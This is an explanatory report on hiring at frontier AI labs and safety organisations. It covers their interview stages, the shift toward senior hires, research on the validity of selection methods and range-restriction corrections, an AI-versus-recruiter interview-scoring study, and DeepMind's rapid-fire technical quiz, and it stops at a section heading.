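# Hiring at frontier AI labs and AI safety organisations: how interviews, rapid-fire rounds and take-home tests select candidates

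## Who is hired, and through which stages

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A smaller group of AI safety organisations studies those models from outside. Both kinds of employer receive many more applications than they have posts, and they select candidates in stages. Applicants first submit a written application, then face some mix of spoken technical questions, programming under observation, tasks done alone, paid trials and conversations about values.

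It is hard to say how well these stages select candidates, because no lab seems to have published a full study comparing candidates' scores with their later work. The available evidence is employers' own statements, mostly anonymous reports from candidates, and a large body of research on hiring in other fields. A company's description of its interviews is decent evidence of what happens in them, but it gives little evidence that they pick the right people.

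### The employers and the jobs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its stockholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini. The three compete for the same people. Fortune (2025), drawing on a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, wrote that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

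METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, benchmarks and the pace of progress. All three safety organisations are far smaller than the labs and want to hire many of the same people.

On paper there are three main technical jobs. A research scientist decides what to investigate, designs the experiments and interprets the results. A research engineer builds and runs the experiments, writing the training code, data pipelines and software that tests a finished model. A software engineer builds the products and the computing systems they run on.

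Anthropic and OpenAI give engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff". In *Join the team making AI safe*, an earlier version of its careers page, Anthropic said that its engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers had engineers among the authors. But the interviews still distinguish between the two. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews that way, and promises them as much influence over the company's direction as anyone else once hired. So the role a candidate applies for seems to affect the interviews more than the job itself.

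The best evidence on the working day is a survey by Anthropic (2025), though it goes out of date quickly. In August 2025, the company asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used Claude. Each day, 55% used it to debug code, 42% to understand existing code and 37% to build new features. They mostly kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste" for themselves, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

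*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. The ratio is rough because it compares the running time of agents under an employee's direction with an assumed 40-hour week, as Token Runner's commentary on the study, *The Missing Junior* (2026), explains. Employees also spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage.

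An engineer at Anthropic in late 2026, then, spends much of the day setting tasks for AI agents, reading their output and deciding whether to trust it. The work is probably similar at DeepMind and METR, though that is a guess. A hiring test that matched the job well in 2023 may therefore now test a part of it that agents do.

### From application to offer

OpenAI's *Interview guide* sets out what happens after someone applies for a job such as software engineer. The company warns that details vary by role.

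A recruiter reads the résumé, usually within a week, but only briefly because there are so many applicants. In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a public question-and-answer session, company recruiter Sarah Warkov said she was reviewing more than 1,000 applicants a month for the robotics group alone. She looks for people who have built something from start to finish and can quantify the result. She also searches the results of Rubik's Cube competitions for people to approach.

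If the résumé passes, the candidate has an introductory call with a recruiter or the hiring manager about experience, motives and goals. Warkov's usual questions include why the candidate is interested in OpenAI and what their biggest technical challenge was. Warkov advises candidates to write their stories down beforehand and practise until they can tell each one clearly in two to three minutes, which means the call partly measures who has rehearsed.

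OpenAI calls the next stage a skills-based assessment. Depending on the team, it may be a pair coding interview, a take-home project, a technical test, or a combination of these. For coding interviews, Warkov tells candidates to revise data structures and algorithms and to get used to CoderPad, a shared online editor without the autocomplete and debugger programmers normally have. Candidates should expect to explain their thinking aloud as they type.

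Those who pass go on to the final interviews, which take four to six hours with four to six people over one or two days. These are held by video unless the candidate prefers the San Francisco office. Interviewers concentrate on the candidate's own field and try to push the candidate beyond what is comfortable. In engineers, they look for a well-designed solution, good code, fast performance and thorough tests, and they also assess communication and collaboration. OpenAI promises a decision within a week and may ask for references. The waits it quotes add up to about a month, not including the time needed to schedule interviews.

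Anthropic's current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, does not list the hiring stages or give the number of hours involved. Interviews take place over Google Meet. Technical candidates write code live in Colab, a shared notebook for running programs, or in CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform. Candidates for other roles discuss how they think through problems.

The clearest difference is that Anthropic lets technical candidates look things up. In the older version of the page, it compared this to ordinary work and asked candidates to share their screens while they wrote, ran and debugged their solutions. Speed still matters, so it also tells them to know basic syntax and standard libraries to avoid losing time to searches.

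Both companies are describing their own hiring, and neither explains here how an interviewer scores an hour of live coding. OpenAI does say it wants every candidate to go through a consistent process, which is one feature of a structured interview.

The formats have settled names:

- In a rapid-fire round, an interviewer asks many short technical questions aloud, and the candidate must answer each at once without looking anything up.
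- In a live coding interview, the candidate writes code while an interviewer watches, usually explaining it aloud.
- A take-home test is a task the candidate does alone, in their own working environment, within a set time.
- A work trial is a period of days or weeks, usually paid, in which the candidate does real or realistic work with the team.
- A structured interview gives every candidate the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide.
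- A culture interview covers the candidate's values and reasons for wanting the job.

A work sample is a test that consists of a piece of the job itself, as many take-home tests and work trials do. METR, Apollo and Epoch in particular use paid tasks and trials. The formats differ in validity (how well a score predicts later performance) and reliability (whether the same person would get the same score again). An employer that uses several in sequence hopes that one will reveal what another misses.

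### Applicants, hires and growth

The labs were small until recently. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By September 2025 OpenAI had passed 3,000, according to its recruiter Red Avila, who remembered joining when the goal was a company of 300. In August 2026 OpenAI had 749 open jobs across 33 teams, according to *OpenAI hiring trends* by FirstIn, a small site that archives public job boards.

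Revenue figures suggest that Anthropic has a little over 5,000 employees. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million, based on twelve months of revenue. Dividing the nine months of revenue by that figure gives about 5,000 people, and including the missing quarter would raise the estimate a little.

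*What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an outside analysis by besthub.dev based on 1,680 résumés, reports that Anthropic hired 686 engineers in 2025 and another 455 by June 2026. The source is weak. It finds that 13.7% of the engineers hold doctorates, while Anthropic says about half of its technical staff do. Researchers may explain part of the gap, because a count of engineers would leave them out. Anthropic's figure may also be out of date, because the company made the same claim in 2025 and has grown a great deal since then.

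If the count is even roughly right, more than half of the engineers had been at the company for less than a year. Many of the people judging candidates must therefore be new themselves, and have had little time to see how the candidates they liked turned out.

The labs' figures do not give the selection ratio, the share of candidates who get hired. Warkov's thousand applicants a month would come to 12,000 a year. Even if the robotics group hired 100 of them, a lot for one group, the ratio would be below 1%.

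### The move towards senior hires

Junior people make up a shrinking share of hires. Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, while the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. These figures cover technical departments as a whole, though some accounts describe them as figures for engineers. Postings for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025, and by April 2026 engineering and research teams were giving junior posts less priority.

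Anthropic very likely employs more junior technical people than it used to, even though their share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size in a year, while technical staff went from 61% of the total to 56%. Multiplying the changes together (3 × 56/61 × 14/21) gives about 1.8 times as many junior technical staff as before. The figures cover slightly different periods, so this is a rough estimate.

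Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the change in an interview with the magazine Reason, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments. Claude now does much of that work, so the scarce skill is knowing which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic pays for people who have spent years learning it.

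The company's managers give a similar account. In an April 2026 survey that Token Runner quotes from the study, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people. A majority said they now looked for different skills. Wilmers and colleagues report that autonomy and judgment now take priority over technical domain expertise and implementation. Their data also included hiring scorecards, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

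Some suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells AI agents benefits from the impression that they replace junior staff. Bot Mutiny notes that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing so close to the share sale. But the pattern also appears outside Anthropic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The result held when they excluded technology firms.

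In *A proposal*, Seldo (2026) gives an explanation based more on tests. The old coding interview measured skills that agents now supply, and employers have not worked out how to interview for the ones that remain. They can still inspect a senior candidate's ten years of finished projects, but they have very little besides the interview to judge a junior candidate by, so the junior becomes the riskier hire when the interview stops being informative. This seems plausible and is compatible with Clark's account. A better test would get some junior applicants hired if Seldo is partly right, but would do little for them if Clark's account is the whole explanation.

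### The two kinds of error

An employer can hire someone who turns out to do the job badly, or reject someone who would have done it well.

A bad hire takes up the attention of the colleagues with the least to spare, and attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck on what agents can produce, and calculate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Agents may also make a person's poor judgment more harmful. One security engineer in the 2025 survey recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. A weak hire might have approved it. At a small safety organisation, one weak hire is also a much larger share of the staff.

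Rejecting a good candidate hurts an employer, but the mistake is almost impossible to see. Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews and generally asks people to wait 12 months before applying again. It never sees most rejected candidates at work, so its interviewers don't learn that they misjudged someone unless that person does something impressive at a rival. Managers hear about every bad hire but about hardly any of the good candidates they missed. This is likely to raise the hiring bar over time, whether or not it should be higher.

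FirstIn's archive shows that by August 2026 an OpenAI research post in robustness and safety training had been open for 3.2 years, and one in alignment for two years. If each is a single unfilled post, OpenAI has spent years turning people down for work it says it needs. But they may just be standing advertisements through which OpenAI hires repeatedly.

Adding a test reduces the number of bad hires but also rejects more good candidates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them would do the job well. A test passes 80% of those 50 and 5% of everybody else. That lets through 40 good candidates and about 48 weak ones, so an employer who hired everyone who passed would be wrong more than half the time. A second test with the same error rates would leave 32 good candidates and two or three weak ones. Together, the two tests would remove nearly all the weak candidates,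 but also 18 of the 50 good ones. An employer with 20 posts could still fill them all and would not notice the loss, but one with 40 posts would have too few candidates.

The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests reward fluent talk under time pressure, the second will pass many of the same weak candidates as the first, and the slower speakers rejected in the first round will never reach it.

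## How a hiring test is judged, and what research finds

To find out whether a hiring test works, an employer needs two numbers for each person: a score from before the hire and a measure of how well they later did the job. Psychologists have collected such pairs for decades, but mostly in ordinary jobs, so their averages may not hold at a frontier lab. The arithmetic still applies there, and it explains how a lab could run the same interview for years without learning whether it works.

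### Validity and reliability

Researchers express validity as a correlation between test scores and job performance. A validity of 0 means the score doesn't help predict someone's work, and 1 means it predicts the work perfectly. The best single methods reach roughly 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that scores account for, so a test with a validity of 0.42 accounts for only about 18%. The rest depends on things the test missed or that happened later, such as which manager the new hire was given.

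Reliability is low when interviewers disagree. If two interviewers watch the same candidate and one gives a score of four out of five while the other gives two, at least one score reflects the interviewer more than the candidate. Researchers often express reliability as the correlation between two interviewers' scores. Reliability limits validity, because the random part of a score can't predict anything. Validity can be no higher than the square root of reliability, so an interview with a reliability of 0.5 has a validity of at most 0.71, even if it covers exactly the right things.

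Averaging several judgments cancels some of the noise. Suppose four interviewers judge the same quality independently, each with a reliability of 0.5. Their average has a reliability of 0.8 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and its validity is about a quarter higher than a single interviewer's. OpenAI's final round, with its four to six interviewers, may benefit from this. The gain is smaller if each interviewer covers a different subject or hears what the others thought before scoring. Even a highly reliable test is no use if it measures something irrelevant to the job, such as a programmer's height.

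Measures of job performance are noisy too. Most studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cite average correlations between raters of 0.60 for simpler jobs and 0.48 for complex ones. This noise makes a test seem to predict the work itself, which is what the employer cares about, less well than it does. Researchers therefore divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. A reliability of 0.60 raises the estimate by 29%, from 0.32 to 0.41, for example.

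### What a given validity is worth

Even a modest validity is worth a good deal to an employer with many applicants. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and the employer hires the 30 with the highest scores, a selection ratio of 3%. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), those 30 average about 2.27 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one of them on either side of the mean. The hires' expected advantage on the job, again in standard deviations, is then:

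expected advantage = validity × average test score of those hired

With a validity of 0.42, the advantage is 0.95, so the average hire would outperform about 83% of the applicants. With a validity of 0.33, the advantage falls to 0.75. At 0.19, it falls to 0.43, and the average hire would outperform only about two thirds of the applicants.

Even with a validity of 0.42, four or five of the 30 hires would do the job worse than the average applicant. With a validity of 0.19, about ten would.

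The selection ratio, or the share of applicants hired, matters as much as the test. If the employer needed 500 people from the same 1,000 applicants, its hires would average only 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Even with a validity of 0.42, their average advantage on the job would be 0.34 standard deviations. An employer that hires 3% of applicants gets a larger advantage from a test with a validity of only 0.19. A famous lab that attracts many applicants and hires few can therefore end up with strong staff despite weak interviews, and may well wrongly credit the interviews.

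These figures assume that scores and performance are normally distributed and that the relation between them is linear, so an extra point of score brings the same expected gain at the top of the range as in the middle. For an employer that hires the top 3%, linearity is the more worrying assumption, because the real advantage is smaller if higher scores stop predicting better performance above some level. The example also assumes that everyone accepts the offer. Sackett and colleagues point out that the best candidates are the most likely to have several offers, which is surely true of people whom Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all want.

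### Why the hires alone give a misleading answer

Suppose the employer now compares the test scores of its 30 hires with their work a year later. It will probably find almost no relation, because all 30 scored near the top and their scores differ too little to show one. Because of this effect, called range restriction, the employer may dismiss a useful test.

The standard correction needs a quantity called U, the applicants' spread of scores divided by the hires' spread. If r is the correlation among the hires, the estimated correlation among all applicants is:

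r' = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Choosing people by their test scores narrows the range of scores, but it doesn't change how much performance rises with each point or how widely performance varies among people with the same score. Suppose the correlation among hires is 0.20 and the variance of their performance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1. The test then accounts for 0.04 of that variance and everything else for 0.96. If the applicants' scores are twice as spread out, so that U is 2, the part due to the test becomes four times as large, or 0.16, while the rest stays at 0.96. The total variance is then 1.12. The correlation among applicants is 0.40 (the square root of 0.16) divided by the square root of 1.12, or 0.38, which is about as high as for any hiring test.

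The distortion is large when an employer hires only a small share of applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that when an employer takes the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants. When it takes the top 1%, the figure is 31%. For the employer that hired 30 people out of 1,000, it is about 35%. Running the formula backwards turns a true validity of 0.42 into roughly 0.16 among the 30 hires, or 0.12 if the employer measured performance by supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.60.

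With 30 people, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so the employer might well find a negative correlation for an excellent test. To have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.12 from zero, it would need about 500 hires. Anthropic could attempt such a study if besthub.dev's count of 686 engineers hired in 2025 is roughly right, but a small safety organisation would have too few hires.

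Anthropic calls its take-home test for performance engineers predictive. The strength of such a claim depends on how many people it is based on and whether any of them scored low. Because of range restriction, a relation between test scores and job performance that is clear among hires is probably stronger among applicants. But an employer can correct for range restriction only if it has kept the scores of the people it rejected.

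### What the studies found

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised the research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Researchers had cited it more than 6,500 times by 2023, and for decades the accepted view was that a hiring system should centre on a test of general cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues reviewed the same subject in a paper published online in 2021 and in print in 2022. Both papers draw on meta-analyses, which average the results of many separate studies.

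| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate | Low end across settings | Expected advantage, 30 hired from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.43 |

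The "low end" is the validity that a method would fall below in about one setting in ten.

Structured interviews rank first in this table, and unstructured ones, in which the interviewer improvises, rank last. On average, a structured interview has more than twice the validity of an unstructured one. For an employer that interviews every serious candidate anyway, adding structure is probably one of the cheapest improvements available, but it doesn't guarantee high validity. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the practical consequences, gives a range of 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews across the middle 80% of settings. A structured interview near the bottom of that range is no better than the average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues suspect that some employers design their procedures much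 more carefully than others, and that studies also differ in what they count as good performance.

Hiring methods built around a particular job, such as work samples and questions about what a candidate did in a comparable situation, predict performance better than measures of general traits do. Because of that focus, candidates can improve their scores by studying. This is fair to them, but it gives an advantage to those with time to prepare.

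Years of experience predict job performance very poorly, with an estimated validity of 0.07, down from an estimate of 0.18 in 1998. This is a problem for employers that are moving towards senior hires. Jack Clark argued for experienced researchers because of their intuition, but a lab that used length of service to judge intuition would learn very little.

Work trials have no revised validity figure. The closest method in the 1998 summary is a "job tryout procedure", with a validity of 0.44. Sackett and colleagues left it out of their revision because they had too little information.

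### Why the estimates fell

The main reason is that researchers misapplied the range-restriction formula, which is itself sound. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, which is quicker, they test current employees and compare the scores with the employees' current ratings. About 80% of the studies behind the averages were concurrent.

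In a concurrent study, the employees were hired on some other basis, perhaps an interview or a reference, so their scores on the new test vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the new test correlates 0.5 with the original hiring method, and the employer hired 30% of applicants, the spread of employees' scores is still 90% of the spread among applicants. Unless the test closely resembles the original method, the right correction for the reduced spread is usually under 10%.

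But a concurrent study has no applicants in it, so U can't be calculated from it. Earlier researchers took U from the few predictive studies that reported it, where restriction was often severe, and applied it to all the studies. The old estimate for structured interviews started from a raw correlation of 0.28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51, using an average U of 1.47 that came from only 14 of 245 studies.

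Some corrections had even less evidence to support them. One meta-analysis of interviews assumed, without data, that employers in its concurrent studies had hired only 5% of applicants. This assumption led to a validity estimate of 0.70 for structured interviews, which Sackett and colleagues cut to 0.45.

The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. The 1998 figure rested on a 1974 narrative review. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with one from a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies, all but one of them concurrent. That meta-analysis rightly did not correct for range restriction. Because the lower figure comes from better data, it is harder to dismiss as the product of a statistical choice.

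According to the 2023 follow-up, practitioners reacted partly with relief, because they had never been able to reproduce the old figures in their own companies and had wondered what they were doing wrong. One reviewer of the original paper asked why it hadn't appeared 40 years earlier.

Employers can recover much of the lost validity by combining methods. When Sackett and colleagues averaged over every combination of one to five common methods, the mean validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 under the new estimates. The best weighting of six methods reached 0.61, or 0.56 without cognitive ability tests. These figures are for a single weighted total, in which a strong interview can make up for a mediocre test. The labs run their stages one after another, so a candidate who fails an early coding round can't make up for it in a later interview.

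### The dispute over the correction

Some researchers dispute the lower figures. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) sets out conditions under which range restriction can be serious even in concurrent studies. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran objected more broadly. They cited evidence that cognitive tests show similar raw correlations in predictive and concurrent studies, and inferred that range restriction must be about equally severe in both.

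Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answered that the comparison mixes predictive studies in which the employer used the test to decide whom to hire with those in which it did not. They cite a 1984 review in which the average raw validity of cognitive tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 in predictive studies where the employer used them. One would expect this pattern if using a test narrows the range of scores, although the gaps are not very large.

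Much of the argument is about the US Employment Service's hundreds of studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery. John Hunter's 1983 analysis of them produced the well-known validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled employees from many different jobs to stand in for applicants. Their scores were 50% more spread out than those of employees in a typical single study. Ones and Viswesvaran want to keep his 50% estimate. Sackett and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer studies of about 38,000 people, adjusting for the fact that applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, and found that the spread was only 6% greater.

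They also report a later reanalysis of Hunter's older studies, which, with the same adjustment, implies that employees' scores had 86% of the applicants' spread. This supports the critics slightly, since the revised estimate doesn't correct for this difference in spread. But putting 86% into the formula raises the validity of cognitive ability only from 0.31 to about 0.35, still well below the old figure of 0.51.

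Sackett and colleagues seem to have the stronger case on the averages. Their sensitivity analysis, which assumes as much indirect restriction as they find plausible, raises the estimated validity of structured interviews only from 0.42 to 0.45. But Oh and colleagues may be right about employers like frontier labs. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction in a concurrent study can be substantial when the new test correlates above 0.70 with the original basis for hiring and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They consider this combination rare. A lab that hired 3% of its applicants through coding interviews, then tried out a new coding interview on its staff, would fit it very well and should correct for restriction.

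The estimate for cognitive ability may fall further. A newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, described in the 2023 follow-up, puts it at 0.23. The researchers who conducted it suggest that manufacturing dominated the older data, while work now depends more on teams. Ones and Viswesvaran worried that the newer studies came disproportionately from researchers promoting rival tests. Paul Sackett, who worked on both projects, and his colleagues replied that a preliminary check had found no such bias. The dispute was still going in September 2025, when critics including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

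Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, makes the opposite criticism and calls the use of corrected validities in hiring dubious altogether. He argues that range restriction is part of the real world, so a corrected figure describes a situation no employer is in. This seems to go too far, because an employer choosing among applicants wants to know how the test works among applicants, and data on the hires alone can't show that. His objection is more useful as a warning about corrections much larger than the evidence supports.

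### An AI evaluator against human recruiters

Nearly all this research concerns human interviewers. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Monash University in Australia, describes a study in which an AI system and professional recruiters scored the same interviews. The researchers then checked how the candidates were doing a year later.

The researchers advertised three real jobs in the United States from April 2024, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They assigned applicants to groups at random. Most were invited to a recorded audio or video interview with no interviewer present. Another 94 got a live interview over Zoom, and a control group of 667 only had to confirm that they were still interested.

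In the recorded interview, candidates answered five standard questions, such as how they had handled a change of course during a project, and had up to two minutes for each answer. Four experienced recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored 1,019 of these interviews on the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI tool used only transcripts. When all four recruiters scored the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66.

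About twelve months after the applications, the researchers found roughly 80% of the candidates on LinkedIn. Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. Among candidates who had been unemployed, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 7.9 points more likely to have found work if the score came from the AI tool, and 1.2 points more likely if it came from a recruiter.

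Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI tool predicts success substantially better than recruiters, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On both of these outcomes, which the researchers registered in advance, the gap between the tool and the recruiters is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could still explain it. The gap is clearer on a third outcome, whether the candidate held a senior job title (6.1 points for the AI tool and −1.2 for the recruiters). But the researchers had not registered that outcome, and a job title a year later partly reflects the rank a person already had.

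Neither evaluator predicted the outcomes well. The AI scores accounted for 1.4% to 2.5% of the differences in outcomes, equivalent to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.16. These correlations aren't comparable with the validities in the table, because nobody rated the candidates' work. The first outcome counts someone who stayed in a job they liked as a failure and someone who left a bad job for another bad one as a success.

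The AI tool's makers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews that human experts had rated, so it learned from judgments like the recruiters' own. Its advantage over them, if real, could simply be that it is more reliable. The recruiters' scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their scores for the first answer, while the tool's correlations were around 0.5. The recruiters seem to have made up their minds early and learned little from the remaining four questions. Their scores also became less predictive as the day went on. There were only four recruiters, so these may be personal habits, but an employer could guard against them without any AI by having a different person score each answer.

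The experiment also shows that a test can put applicants off before anyone marks it. In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those asked to record one. People with the strongest résumés dropped out of the recorded interview at about the same rate as everybody else, so the employer lost more than half of its applicants without ending up with a stronger group. A separate survey suggested that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and thought employers invited more candidates to them.

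In two other recent field experiments, which Avery and colleagues mention, an AI agent interviewed candidates in real time. The comparison group was interviewed by a human in Jabarian and Henkel (2025) and had no interview in Aka and colleagues (2025). Both studies looked at how candidates fared with human evaluators later in the hiring process. That is useful to a recruiter, but an interview that identifies people the next interviewer will like may not identify people who can do the job.

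### From ordinary jobs to a frontier lab

Sackett and colleagues say their averages indicate which methods are likely to be useful, but warn against treating them as estimates for any one setting. This warning applies especially to research and engineering at a frontier lab, because the studies lean towards simpler jobs, where large samples are easier to get, and none of the meta-analyses gives a separate figure for work like AI research.

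Some of the findings probably carry over to labs. It is hard to see why fixed questions and a scoring guide would help in choosing accountants but not engineers. Sackett and colleagues similarly see no obvious reason why the type of job should matter for job knowledge tests. It is therefore reasonable to bet that structured interviews also work better than unstructured ones at a lab, but not that the figure of 0.42 holds there.

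Performance is also harder to measure at AI labs. If supervisors' ratings of people in complex jobs correlate at only 0.48, lab managers' ratings may agree even less, because an experiment's success depends partly on luck. When AI agents write most of the code, a manager also has to work out how much of a good result came from the employee's judgment. A lab's interviews could therefore be excellent, but its performance measures too poor to show it.

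Most tests measure what someone can do with full effort over a short period, which psychologists call maximum performance. The job depends on typical performance over months, including whether the person keeps checking an agent's output when nobody is watching. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict maximum performance better than typical performance. An hour of live coding also favours maximum performance, and a strict time limit may reward speed that the job doesn't need.

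Earlier screening leaves candidates at a lab's later interviews more alike than the original applicants were. This weakens the next test by an amount that depends on how similar it is to the earlier one. Suppose a lab keeps the top 10% at one stage. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if that stage correlates 0.5 with the next, the spread of scores at the next stage falls by only 11%. If both are coding tests that correlate 0.8, it falls by 32%, and a validity of 0.42 among all applicants drops to roughly 0.30 among those who remain. A second coding round therefore adds less than its results in an unscreened group would suggest, and a stage that measures something different may be more useful even if its own validity is lower.

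It is harder to judge how useful a cognitive ability test would be at a frontier lab. Applicants are presumably an able group already, so the test would reveal smaller differences between them. But cognitive ability has long been the best predictor of how well people learn, and much of the job is learning, because the work changes every few months as the models improve. Nobody seems to have published data showing which effect is larger.

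A lab could learn more about its own tests by studying them than by reading any meta-analysis. The cleanest method is to give a new test to every candidate, withhold the scores from the people who decide, and compare the scores of those hired with their performance a year or two later. Because the scores play no part in hiring, their spread among hires stays much closer to their spread among applicants. Anthropic's study of its workforce already drew on hiring scorecards, so the company appears to hold at least half of the data it would need to examine its existing interviews. It would still have to finish before the job changed again, because a test that predicts the performance of engineers who write their own code may not do so for engineers who supervise agents.

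## Rapid-fire technical rounds at DeepMind and Mechanize

A rapid-fire round is essentially an oral exam in which the interviewer works down a list of questions and marks each answer right or wrong. DeepMind made the format well known among AI researchers. Mechanize, a small company that sells training environments to the labs, also relied on tests of quick recall until it decided that other interviews worked better.

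Neither DeepMind nor Mechanize has published its questions or marking scheme. Most of the detail comes from candidates, many of them anonymous and some still unhappy with the process.

### DeepMind's two-hour quiz

*Research Engineer Interview* (2019), an anonymous Glassdoor review by a research engineer whom DeepMind hired, describes the quiz. It was a two-hour video call in September 2018 with four interviewers, one each for mathematics, computer science, machine learning and statistics. One question was "What is a Jacobian?" (the matrix of first derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs). The engineer guessed they had scored 80% to 85%, and went through to a coding interview. If the guess was right, DeepMind didn't require near-perfect answers.

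Omar Reid, who passed the quiz in June 2019, gives a similar account in *How To Destroy the DeepMind Research Quiz*, published in Towards Data Science. The computer science questions covered threading, deadlocks, sorting algorithms and networking, and mostly asked for definitions. In the mathematics part, candidates had to differentiate or integrate an expression by hand. DeepMind suggested preparing with two textbooks, three online courses and first-year lecture notes from Cambridge. Reid had a month, so he asked people who had taken the quiz what to study, read one textbook and made a flashcard for anything that could be phrased as a "what is" question. He failed a later interview and put the flashcards online.

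Reid says the month of studying gave him a much better understanding of his field. But if flashcards are the best preparation, the quiz must partly reward recent revision. A researcher who learned the same material ten years ago and looks things up when necessary would score lower despite being just as good at the job.

The most critical account is Glassdoor's *Research Scientist Interview* (2020), by a candidate who went through two rounds of questions in January 2020 and found most of them high-school level. She complained that the interviewer ran the quiz like a computer, "freezing" whenever she tried to start a conversation. The review is scathing about DeepMind throughout, so its tone warrants some caution, but the questions it lists are consistent with the other accounts. They include "What is a conjugate prior?", "What is a Turing machine?" and one about the difference between dependence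 and correlation.

The last of these questions shows what an interviewer can miss by marking answers only as right or wrong. An adequate answer is that correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so they can depend on each other and still have a correlation of zero. A better answer gives an example. If x is a random number spread evenly around zero, x completely determines x², but the correlation between them is zero. Both answers would get the same mark, although the second is much better evidence that the candidate understands the subject.

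Interviewers may have a reason to behave like this. In *Common patterns in technical interviewing* (2022), Marton Trencseni, a hiring manager who used to interview data engineers and data scientists at Facebook, says the company gave him a script of 15 to 20 points to finish in an hour. It trained him to hurry slow candidates along because the hiring committee wanted evidence on every part. If he didn't finish, the candidate might have to sit through an extra interview. An interviewer with such a script can't stop for a discussion, however good it is. DeepMind's interviewers may have had similar instructions, though that is a guess.

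### What DeepMind uses now

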